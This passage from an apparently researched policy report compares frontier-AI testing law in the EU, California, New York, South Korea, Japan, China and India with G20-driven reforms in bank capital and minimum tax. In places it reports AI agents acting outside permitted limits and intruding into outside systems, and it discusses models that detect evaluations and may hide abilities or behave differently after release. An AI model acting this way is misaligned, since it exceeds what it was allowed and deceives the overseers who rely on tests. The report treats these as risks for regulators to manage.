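The Act regulates "high-risk" applications separately. In July 2026 EU legislators amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). They postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The delay did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

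*Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate each model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to attack it themselves to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act creates a legal duty to test, which no G20 declaration contains. But it doesn't specify which tests to run, set a pass mark or require the developer to get permission to release a model. Most of the detail is in a code of practice.

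### What the code of practice adds

The code is voluntary, and a developer can sign it to show how it complies with Article 55. A developer that doesn't sign, as Meta chose not to in 2025, must still show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. Under the code's own text, even adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets deadlines for steps before a model's release. A signatory writes a frontier safety framework and confirms it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy within five business days. During development, the signatory runs lighter tests at points it has chosen and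 justified, such as after a certain amount of training.

Before the model reaches the market, the signatory must identify its systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat the full assessment. According to Help Net Security, the Commission expects developers to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. This list specifies what to test for much more clearly than the word "safety" in a G20 text.

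Signatories also send the AI Office a report on the model before placing it on the market, according to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by the law firm BCLP. The code lets a developer acting in good faith send an interim report first and the full one up to fifteen business days later, when customers may already be using the model. BCLP also lists the code's reporting deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It attributes these deadlines to the AI Act, but Article 55 of the Act requires only reporting "without undue delay".

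Under the code's fourth commitment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable, and otherwise to withhold it. They write the criteria for "acceptable" themselves, which was also the main weakness of the Seoul commitments. Unlike a Seoul signatory, an EU signatory has to justify its criteria to a regulator that can disagree and impose a fine.

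CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the chapter sets a minimum standard well beyond what the industry was doing, and that it could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopt it. This seems right about the process, because a signatory has to assess a model before release and show a regulator how it did so, whereas the Seoul text allowed companies to do much less. It is less clear that the chapter will change release decisions, because a company under commercial pressure can still conclude that its own model is acceptable.

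### What the Commission can do

Developers had to follow Article 55 from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents and information. If the answers are inadequate, it can demand access to the model and evaluate it, using independent experts if it wishes. It can then require changes, and ultimately act against the model itself.

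Under *Article 93*, the European Commission "may request" that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. This wording is softer than the press coverage suggests, but a developer that ignores a request risks a fine, so the request works much like an order. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". For a restriction or recall, the article requires only that the step be necessary and appropriate.

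Article 93 also lets the Commission turn a company's promise into a legal obligation. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers during the dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding by decision and close the case. The developer then risks a penalty if it breaks the commitment. The Commission can do this without a new parliamentary vote or the agreement of other governments.

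Fines can reach 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine developers for breaking the Act's substantive rules, refusing to hand over information, giving misleading answers or denying evaluators access to a model. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

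EU law does not require approval before a model is released. Developers must notify the Commission that the model exists and assess its risks. Signatories of the code must complete the full assessment and submit their report before launch. The Commission may learn enough beforehand to object, but if it does nothing, the release is lawful as far as this requirement is concerned. By contrast, a company can't sell a new medicine until the regulator approves it.

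The Act is also weaker on models that stay inside the company. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But Article 55 covers risks that stem from "the development" of a systemic-risk model, and the code requires signatories to manage risks over a model's whole life, so lawyers could argue over how far the Act applies to a new model that breaks out of a test environment months before its launch.

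### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's first formal step was to request information from AI companies. The AI Office sent the first requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, which looks like a mistake, since Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

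According to Mondaq, the Commission sent requests about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries and had stayed out of informal talks. Reports that it questioned that many companies about safety are therefore a little misleading. A separate set of requests dealt with security, independent outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, though its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

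The documents were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler comments that they were not that simple. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions on Article 55. Such requests are a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, when a journalist asked its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, about OpenAI agents that had acted outside their permitted limits. Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) describes this as the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents. The Commission is also building secure test environments to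 examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The European Commission is still far from ordering a recall, even if it can threaten one. In the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where talks are not enough. There is a good case for starting with talks, because the rules are new and a developer that expects a fine for every admission will admit less. But critics already thought the EU was slow. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reported that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, complained of Europe's "silence" after the first known autonomous intrusion by AI agents. The intrusion came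 days before the Commission's power to fine took effect.

Staffing may be a harder constraint than willingness. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety at 40. The think tank Pour Demain, whose findings Lawfare summarises, judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Forty people can read many reports, but independently testing every major release from a dozen or so developers would take more work.

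Schwab and colleagues report the analyst Anton Leicht's view that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that international instruments can't bind a US government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. The questions Brussels sent in August don't refute this view. A better test would be whether the Commission restricts a popular American model over Washington's objections.

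### California and New York

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. It would also have required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it targeted models based on size and cost and could miss dangerous uses of smaller ones.

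A year later he signed SB 53, a more modest law that has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Using published estimates of training compute, Schwab and colleagues put France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere below the compute threshold.

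SB 53 mainly requires large developers to disclose safety information. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. They must also periodically send that office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This last duty addresses some of the risks that a law covering only market release would miss.

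The law doesn't specify any test that a model must pass, and no official approves releases. However, a large developer must follow the framework it has published, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the framework commits the developer to holding back a model above some threshold, the developer must do so. But it can lawfully drop that commitment by changing the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

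The two regimes also differ in how they define harm. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others, which found that the AI Act has no direct equivalent of California's "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident". Neither law has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, and neither requires developers to report near misses. A developer could therefore see the same failure in ten tests without having to tell regulators in California or the EU, if no single case caused enough harm to require a report.

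New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought it close to California's law. The final act requires developers to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours. It also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

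Another California bill, SB 813, proposed a different kind of outside check. Its 2025 version would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. The design is somewhat appealing because it rewards companies for passing a test, but a private certifier that depends on developers for income has a reason to be lenient.

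State laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so developers can't assume that their current duties under those laws will last.

### South Korea, Japan, China and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. If a system was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and meets some further criteria, its developer must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life, and report the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised to hold off on fines for at least the first year. The ministry can also order a company to correct or stop a violation, and for a large developer such an order would matter far more than the fine.

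Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with government policy. It lets the government investigate harmful uses and give advice, but it sets no penalties and requires no test before release. One expert told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies treat ministry guidance as an order. If that is right, the law may have more effect on them than its text suggests, but a foreign developer that doesn't otherwise deal with Japanese ministries has less reason to follow the guidance.

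China's rules come closest to requiring approval before release. Providers of public generative AI services that could sway opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities, and in practice the internet regulator expects them to do this before launch. Under technical requirements that a national standards committee issued in February 2024, to pass, a service should refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer.

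Those numbers show that a state can write a test with a definite result and link it to market access. However, China mostly tests for unlawful or politically sensitive content. A model could refuse every forbidden question about Chinese politics and still be good at breaking into computer networks. The rules also don't cover services that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they do little about models inside a laboratory.

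India briefly went further than any of the Western laws. On 1 March 2024, less than six months after India hosted the G20 summit, its IT ministry told platforms to get explicit government permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-ups objected, and two weeks later the ministry replaced the requirement with advice to label such models. Guidelines from November 2025 recommended relying on existing laws for the time being, although India has since made labels compulsory for certain AI-generated content. The G20 New Delhi Declaration did not require India to adopt the permission rule or keep it.

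| Question | EU | California | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Developers that place models on the EU market | Frontier developers, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers above the threshold | Providers of public AI services |
| Which models trigger it? | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | At least 10²⁶ operations, plus other criteria | Services that could sway public opinion |
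| What do the testers test for? | Systemic risks | Catastrophic risks | Risks over the system's life | Mainly forbidden content |
| Who checks? | The Commission's AI Office | Attorney general and emergency office | Science ministry | Internet regulator |
| Which result bars release? | A risk the developer judges unacceptable, under the code | Whatever the developer's framework says | None | Failing the security assessment |
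| What follows a breach? | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall | Up to $1 million per violation | Orders; up to 30 million won | Orders or suspension of the service |

### One model released in four places

Suppose an American developer had worldwide turnover of €20 billion last year. It has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and plans to release it on the same day in California, France, Japan and India. It has signed the EU code.

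| Place | Tests the law requires before release | Other main duties | Official approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No named test; the assessments in the developer's own framework | Publish the framework and a report on the model; report incidents | No |
| France | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing, and a full systemic-risk assessment | Notify the Commission, send it the framework and model report, report incidents | No |
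| Japan | None | Cooperate with government policy | No |
| India | None | Label certain AI-generated content | No |

The developer has to comply with EU law in France, even if it has no office there. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company outside the EU places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU, whether by download, through a cloud service or as part of an application.

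The maximum EU fine is 3 per cent of the previous year's turnover:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

This is well above the €15 million alternative, which applies only when turnover is below €500 million (€15 million ÷ 0.03). The maximum penalty for a single violation in California is $1 million.

A €600 million fine is about eleven days of this developer's turnover (0.03 × 365). If the company expects to lose more than that by launching a month late, the fine alone may not persuade it to delay. Fast growth weakens the deterrent further, because the Commission calculates the fine from the previous year's turnover. If turnover has since tripled to €60 billion, €600 million is 1 per cent of it. The power to restrict or withdraw a model probably matters more, since it threatens future sales across the EU, but it would be of little use against a model whose weights anyone can download.

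Users in Tokyo and Mumbai may benefit from the European tests anyway, because they get the same model. Researchers disagree about how much. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument by Christoph that AI rules spread less easily than the EU's data protection rules did. A developer can keep one model and write extra documents for Europe, so complying there need not change anything elsewhere. Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that separate versions for each market cost enough to make the code a global baseline for its signatories. Both are probably right, but about different duties. A safeguard trained into a model will tend to apply wherever the model is used, while a report to the AI Office will help protect people in India only if somebody there can read it.

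### What the laws took from declarations

The clearest example of lawmakers borrowing from the OECD is the definition of an AI system. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI using a list of programming techniques, which legislators replaced with wording close to the OECD's. California used very similar language in SB 53. The OECD text was never law, but using it saved legislators work, and a company's lawyers don't have to argue about what AI is in each jurisdiction.

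Agreeing on definitions does not lead to shared duties, however, because the same wording can appear in a strict law or in a document with no legal force. The parts of the AI Act that directly affect developers, such as the threshold and the fines, did not come from the OECD.

The summits contributed something closer to a testing rule. Both the EU code and SB 53 require frameworks broadly like those the Seoul signatories promised to write. The code also commits signatories to taking account of information from bodies such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, where the AI Office has endorsed them for this purpose. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample framework for an imaginary developer that draws on the EU code, existing company policies and SB 53. These three sources seem to overlap considerably, since one document can combine them.

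Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, and California's legislators noted that large developers had already adopted the practice voluntarily. It seems that a few companies started the practice, the summit spread it to more of them, and legislators then added reporting duties and penalties. A declaration can speed up such a process by making an unusual practice look normal, though legislators might still have copied the companies without one.

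Other parts of the laws came from domestic decisions. The figure of 10²⁶ operations appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which his successor revoked. California and South Korea adopted the same number, while EU legislators negotiated their own figure of 10²⁵. The EU legislators had added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, more than a year after the Commission's proposal. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy pushed for self-regulation instead, two months after endorsing the G20 New Delhi Declaration. The declaration's wording leaves room for self-regulation, so it gave them no reason to change their position.

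If the G20 had an influence of its own, it should show up in members outside the OECD, such as China and India, since OECD countries had already accepted the AI Principles through the OECD. But China's testing rules grew out of its long-standing control of online content, and India dropped its permission rule under pressure from its own start-ups. The G20's role looks small.

### Restricting a model without an AI law

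A government may not need a testing law to stop a release. In June 2026 the United States used existing powers to restrict foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, without a new AI statute or a multilateral text. It later lifted the restriction. Also in June, the White House had OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6.

Governments can act faster with existing legal powers than by passing new laws. The EU took more than five years to turn a proposal into an enforceable rule on frontier models, and legislators could not have foreseen every danger when they wrote it. But restricting foreign access to a model doesn't ensure that the model is safe for those who still have access. Other governments can't rely on such a restriction to protect them, or prevent one when their hospitals and companies depend on the model. These governments would gain the most from an agreed rule but have the least power to impose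 one on the United States.

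## How G20 pledges became binding rules in finance and tax

G20 leaders have twice issued non-binding texts that led to binding law. After the 2008 financial crisis, they called for stricter rules on bank capital, and regulators in most large economies now enforce such rules. In 2013, they backed a plan to stop multinational companies shifting profits to low-tax countries, and more than 60 countries now apply a minimum tax that grew out of that work. The leaders' texts had no more legal force than the G20 New Delhi Declaration. Specialists in other bodies developed them into standards, which national governments then made law.

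The finance and tax cases are the best reason to think a G20 pledge could lead to binding rules for frontier AI. But G20 leaders also promised in 2009 to phase out certain fossil-fuel subsidies, and no comparable rules followed. The differences between the three cases give some idea of what a pledge on AI testing would need to become binding.

### Bank capital after 2008

A bank's capital is roughly what its shareholders have invested plus the profits it has kept. Losses on bad loans reduce capital first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before depositors or taxpayers lose anything. In 2008 many large banks had too little capital, and governments spent huge sums rescuing them.

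G20 leaders met for the first time in Washington in November 2008 and agreed on an action plan for financial regulation. At their London summit in April 2009, they turned the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 had founded in 1999, into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), with more members and a broader mandate (Financial Stability Board, 2009). In Pittsburgh that September, they endorsed the FSB's charter (Financial Stability Board, 2009) and set an end-of-2010 deadline for new international rules on the amount and quality of bank capital.

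The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and coordinates the specialist bodies that write most financial standards. Under its revised charter (Financial Stability Board, 2012), member jurisdictions commit to implementing international standards and undergoing periodic peer reviews, and the FSB reports on how well they meet these commitments. The FSB decides by consensus, and the charter is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". The FSB became an association under Swiss law in January 2013 (Financial Stability Board, 2018). This gave it legal personality but no power over its members.

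The capital rules came from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors founded in 1974. It published the Basel III standard in December 2010, within the leaders' deadline. Basel III raised the minimum for common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, from 2 to 4.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. To calculate risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies each loan or investment by a percentage that reflects its risk, so a safe government bond counts for much less than a loan to a struggling company. The Committee also added a buffer of 2.5 per cent, and a bank whose capital falls into the buffer must limit dividends and bonuses.

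For a bank with €100 billion in risk-weighted assets, the change looks like this:

Old minimum: 0.02 × €100 billion = €2 billion

New minimum with buffer: (0.045 + 0.025) × €100 billion = €7 billion

Banks could make themselves look safer by underestimating their risks, so the Committee also set a leverage ratio, which requires a bank's capital to be at least 3 per cent of its exposures, not weighted by risk. Other rules require banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals.

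None of this bound banks until governments acted. The EU did so with Regulation 575/2013, which applied directly to banks in every member state from January 2014. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators adopted a rule in July 2013 under powers Congress had already given them. EU legislators cited the G20's London declaration in the first recital of their regulation, a kind of documentary link that researchers lack for the G20's texts on AI.

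Since 2012, the Basel Committee's reviewers have also compared each member's domestic rules with the standard and published a grade. The programme covers 28 jurisdictions with 90 per cent of the world's banking assets, according to the Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments* (2025). Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the reviewers found the United Kingdom "largely compliant" on two standards, one notch below the top grade. In 2014 they graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. The EU faced no penalty, but the published review showed banks, investors and other regulators exactly where its rules fell short. The G20 Research Group also published a detailed score for the New Delhi promise on AI, but it had no precise standard to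 score against.

### Where Basel III has slipped

The Committee published the last part of Basel III between 2017 and 2019, and members were supposed to apply it from 1 January 2023. By the end of September 2026, three-quarters of them had published all the necessary rules and 47 per cent had them fully in force, according to the Basel Committee (2026). The 47 per cent figure understates progress, because a jurisdiction with even one late rule is not counted. About 85 per cent had the revised rules on credit risk in force, but just over 40 per cent had those on market risk, which covers losses from trading.

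The United States is among the latest. Its regulators proposed their version on 27 July 2023 and replaced it with a second proposal on 19 March 2026 after the industry objected (EY (2026) gives both dates). The first could have raised large banks' capital requirements by up to 20 per cent, while the second would cut them by about 5 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026). On 1 December the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*).

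Other governments responded by delaying their own rules. The United Kingdom postponed its start date to 1 January 2027 to wait for clarity about American plans, according to JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026*. The EU delayed its market-risk rules to the same month, and the Commission considered ways to neutralise their effects, citing the "level playing field" (Global Finance's *Basel III Framework Faces Reworking* (2026)). In *Splintering of the international capital framework*, Blundell describes implementation as "fraught with continuous delays and set-backs".

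Peer review isn't fast enough to prevent this. The Basel Committee does not expect to publish its review of the American rules on risk-weighted assets until the second quarter of 2029, more than six years after the standard was due to take effect. Still, these disputes concern only the last part of the standard. The first part has been law in the United States and Europe for over a decade, and advocates of AI testing rules would welcome a similar result.

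### From profit shifting to a 15 per cent minimum

A multinational company can shift profits to a low-tax country by, for example, giving its patents to a subsidiary there and charging its other subsidiaries to use them. The company then reports the profits in that country instead of where it does most of its work. Governments wanted to stop this because they were short of money after the financial crisis and the public was angry about how little tax some famous companies paid.

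In July 2013 the OECD published a 15-point action plan, which G20 leaders endorsed in St Petersburg that September. The OECD delivered its final package in October 2015. Participating countries agreed to four minimum standards and to peer reviews of how they implemented them. One standard requires large multinationals to report their profits and taxes country by country, which gave tax authorities information they had never had.

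Some of the measures required changing tax treaties, and renegotiating the thousands that existed one at a time would have taken decades. Governments instead wrote a single multilateral convention, which amends an existing treaty between two countries if both have joined the convention and listed that treaty for amendment. The convention opened for signature on 31 December 2016, more than 60 jurisdictions signed it at a first ceremony the following June, and it entered into force in July 2018 after five ratifications. A G20 mandate therefore led to a binding treaty in less than five years, although the United States never signed it.

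In October 2021 more than 130 countries and jurisdictions agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million, wherever they operate, and G20 leaders endorsed the deal in Rome. The OECD published model rules that December. A year later the EU adopted Directive 2022/2523, which required member states to write the rules into national law by the end of 2023. More than 60 countries were applying the tax by August 2026, according to GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026).

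The rules are designed to collect the tax even if a low-tax country refuses to join. Suppose a subsidiary earns €100 million in a country where it pays only 5 per cent. The shortfall is 10 percentage points:

(0.15 − 0.05) × €100 million = €10 million

GGI explains that the low-tax country can collect this money with a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country where the parent company is based can collect it, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can share it. (Companies may exclude some income linked to real staff and buildings. If that came to €20 million here, the top-up would fall to €8 million.) A country that stays out therefore gives the revenue to other countries without keeping the company's taxes low.

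### The exemption for American groups

The United States objected to foreign governments taxing its companies in this way. Congress considered, then dropped, a "revenge tax" aimed at countries that had adopted the minimum tax. In June 2025 the G7 announced an arrangement to exempt American groups (Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026)). On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced that the 147 jurisdictions now taking part had agreed to the arrangement.

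Groups with an American parent can now opt out of the two rules that let other countries collect the top-up, on the grounds that US law already taxes their profits robustly enough (Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026)). The exemption covers financial years from 1 January 2026. Formally, any country with a suitable tax system can qualify, but only the United States did when the OECD announced the exemption, according to RSM (2026). It takes effect in each country once that country adopts it, and the EU has confirmed that it applies there (Fenwick's *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026)).

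The minimum tax has survived in a weaker form. Domestic top-up taxes remain a primary mechanism, so a country can still tax an American company's local subsidiary at 15 per cent (OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026)). But if a low-tax country chooses not to, other countries can no longer step in. Critics say the deal exempts powerful multinationals and locks in billions in lost revenue (RegFollower, 2026). The OECD's business advisory body welcomed it for reducing the risk of double taxation and averting retaliation (Bloomberg Government's *New Global Tax Deal Delivers Clarity, OECD's Business Group Says* (2026)). Both may be right, since the threat of retaliation made the exemption attractive.

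On 24 September 2026 Belgium's Constitutional Court let an American business group continue its challenge to the Belgian version of the last-resort rule, because the rule may still affect American companies' Belgian subsidiaries (Pinner (2026), in *US Group Can Fight Belgian Min. Tax Backstop, Court Says*). The participating jurisdictions are due to reassess the arrangement by 2029.

### The subsidy pledge from the same summit

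At the 2009 Pittsburgh summit, which set the deadline for bank capital, G20 leaders also promised to phase out "over the medium term inefficient fossil fuel subsidies that encourage wasteful consumption" (quoted in IISD's *All Change and No Change*, 2019). They recognised that such subsidies distort markets, hold back investment in clean energy and undermine efforts against climate change, according to IISD's *Delivering on G-20 Commitments* (2010).

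The G20's pledge on fossil fuel subsidies led to little action. An early evaluation by Earth Track and the campaign group Oil Change International found that no G20 member had taken new action because of it. By 2022, when energy prices hit record highs, subsidies in G20 countries exceeded $850 billion. Urazova, Laan and colleagues conclude in *Raising ambition on fossil fuel subsidy reform in G20 countries* that, apart from a few major reforms in large emerging economies, spending had followed world fuel prices rather than policy. Subsidies were $794 billion in 2023, and advanced economies had increased their share by almost 15 per cent in a year (IISD's *Solo Acts* (2025)).

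G20 leaders repeated the pledge in the New Delhi Declaration. Time's *G20 Nations Spending Billions Supporting Fossil Fuel Industry* (2023) called the pledge "a ghost of climate summits past". The leaders left it out in Johannesburg two years later.

The leaders never defined "inefficient," which greatly weakened the pledge because a government could describe any subsidy it wanted to keep as efficient. Fifteen years after Pittsburgh, *Closing off the taps* (Hizliok, Monsignori and Scheer, 2024) compared members' domestic promises. In the table LSE published with the article, Brazil has a partial definition and no deadline, and Argentina has made no domestic commitment.

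The pledge had some effect. Six G20 members, including the United States and China, went through peer reviews of their subsidies, and IISD partly credits the G7 and G20 commitments for some national reforms. Three members have joined a coalition of 17 countries that promise to publish inventories and phase-out plans. But the reviewers had no common standard for calling a subsidy illegitimate. Banking had similar reviews that did use a common standard, so peer review can't be what separates the two cases.

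### What the successful cases had

Five conditions distinguish the two successes from the subsidy pledge reasonably well.

| Condition | Bank capital | Minimum tax | Fossil-fuel subsidies | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing technical body | Basel Committee | OECD tax committees and staff | None with a mandate to write a rule | A network of institutes without China or India |
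| Agreed measure | Capital ratio | Effective tax rate | None for "inefficient" | None for dangerous capability |
| National regulators with existing powers | Bank supervisors | Tax authorities | None over the governments that pay | Strongest in the EU |
| Cost to outsiders | Lost trust and access to markets | Others collect the tax | None | Possible through markets and chips |
| Recent shared crisis | 2008 | Strained budgets and public anger | None comparable | Incidents, but no shared loss |

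Three cases can't show which of these conditions are necessary, especially because the successes had all five to some degree and the failure had almost none. A simpler difference is that governments were restricting companies when they regulated banks and taxed multinationals, but cutting subsidies meant restricting themselves and raising their own voters' fuel bills. Frontier AI looks more like banking in this respect, though governments that treat their developers as national assets will see limits on those developers as partly their own loss.

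The network of AI institutes already does part of what a technical body for AI would do, such as running joint tests and writing guidance. But its members lack authority: most AI institutes test by agreement with developers, whereas the Basel Committee's negotiators come from agencies that can impose its decisions on banks. Widening the network's membership would be easier. The Basel Committee expanded in 2009 to take in all the G20 countries, including China, India and Brazil, and the AI network's members could do the same.

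Many governments would have no agency to apply an international standard for AI. Bank supervisors could adopt Basel III partly because they had been inspecting banks for decades. For AI, only the EU among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied has an evaluating body that can act on its findings, the AI Office, and it has few staff.

Outsiders would face some pressure to comply. A developer that refuses to meet European requirements risks losing European customers, and a country that can't buy advanced chips will struggle to train a frontier model. But the United States holds much of the power over chips and is home to most of the developers a standard would need to reach. As the largest outsider to the minimum tax, it could threaten retaliation, and it got an exemption. In banking, its delay gave others a reason to wait.

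The last condition is a crisis. *The Global Financial Crisis and the Financial Stability Board* (Arner and Taylor, 2009) says that the lack of international coordination was "by no means at the heart" of the crisis, yet leaders still called for more coordination. A crisis can apparently create the will to cooperate even when poor cooperation didn't cause it. The AI incidents of 2026, in which models under test reached outside organisations' systems, alarmed regulators in several countries, but they did not cost governments hundreds of billions, as the bank failures did. It would be reckless to wait for an AI disaster on that scale. The tax case gives some reason to think one might not be needed, since governments acted there after years of pressure rather than a sudden collapse.

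### The missing measure

Frontier AI falls furthest short on an agreed measure of risk. By 2008, bank supervisors had been using capital ratios for twenty years, so the Basel Committee could debate the right number without first inventing the ratio. Legislators writing AI rules have converged on computing power to decide which models to cover, though they disagree on the threshold. But computing power doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, just as a bank's size doesn't show whether it is about to fail.

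To set a limit on how dangerous an AI model can be, regulators would need a test that gives roughly the same result whoever runs it. Supervisors who apply the same rules to the same accounts should calculate the same capital ratio, but two teams testing the same AI model may get quite different results if one is better at drawing out its abilities. Even a perfectly repeatable score on a chemistry exam doesn't measure how many more people could make a weapon with the model's help.

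A model can also distort a test result by behaving differently when it detects a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave leading models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of humans. This shows that models can tell the difference when asked, but not that they act on it. A model that does act on it could refuse dangerous requests in the laboratory and answer them after release, or hide an ability that would delay its launch. Newer models may well be better at detecting tests.

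Bank regulators faced a version of this problem, and they started with crude measures and fixed them later instead of waiting for ones that nobody could manipulate. Some banks shrank their balance sheets just before the end of each quarter, when they had to report their leverage ratio, and expanded them again afterwards. The Basel Committee responded by requiring large banks to also disclose figures based on daily averages. Before 2008, many banks also calculated their own risk weights and looked safer than they were, so the final part of Basel III limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement.

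The comparison with banking is limited. A supervisor who suspects that a bank makes its accounts look better when it reports them can check its records from an ordinary day, but evaluators have no records of an AI model's ordinary use before its release. They can disguise their tests as normal work, study the model's internal workings for signs that it recognises a test, and monitor it after release, but none of these methods is yet reliable enough to support a firm pass mark on its own.

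So the state of evaluation science is a serious obstacle to an international standard that bars the release of any model above a set score, but much less of an obstacle to a standard on procedure. Governments could already agree on which dangers developers must test for, how much access and time outside evaluators get, what a report must contain and how quickly developers must disclose an incident. National regulators would decide for now which test results bar release. A procedural standard would also produce comparable results from many countries, which anyone trying to set a limit later would need.

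### An AI version of the Financial Stability Board

Several writers have suggested copying the finance route. Ahmed, Tobing and Soliman (2023) want the G20 to create a coordinating committee for the governance of AI and data, an idea others had raised before. *Why the G20 Should Lead Multilateral Reform for Inclusive Responsible AI Governance*, their brief for the T20, the group of think tanks that advises the G20, came out three months before the New Delhi summit. It cites the FSB and the profit-shifting project as evidence that the G20 can do this kind of work.

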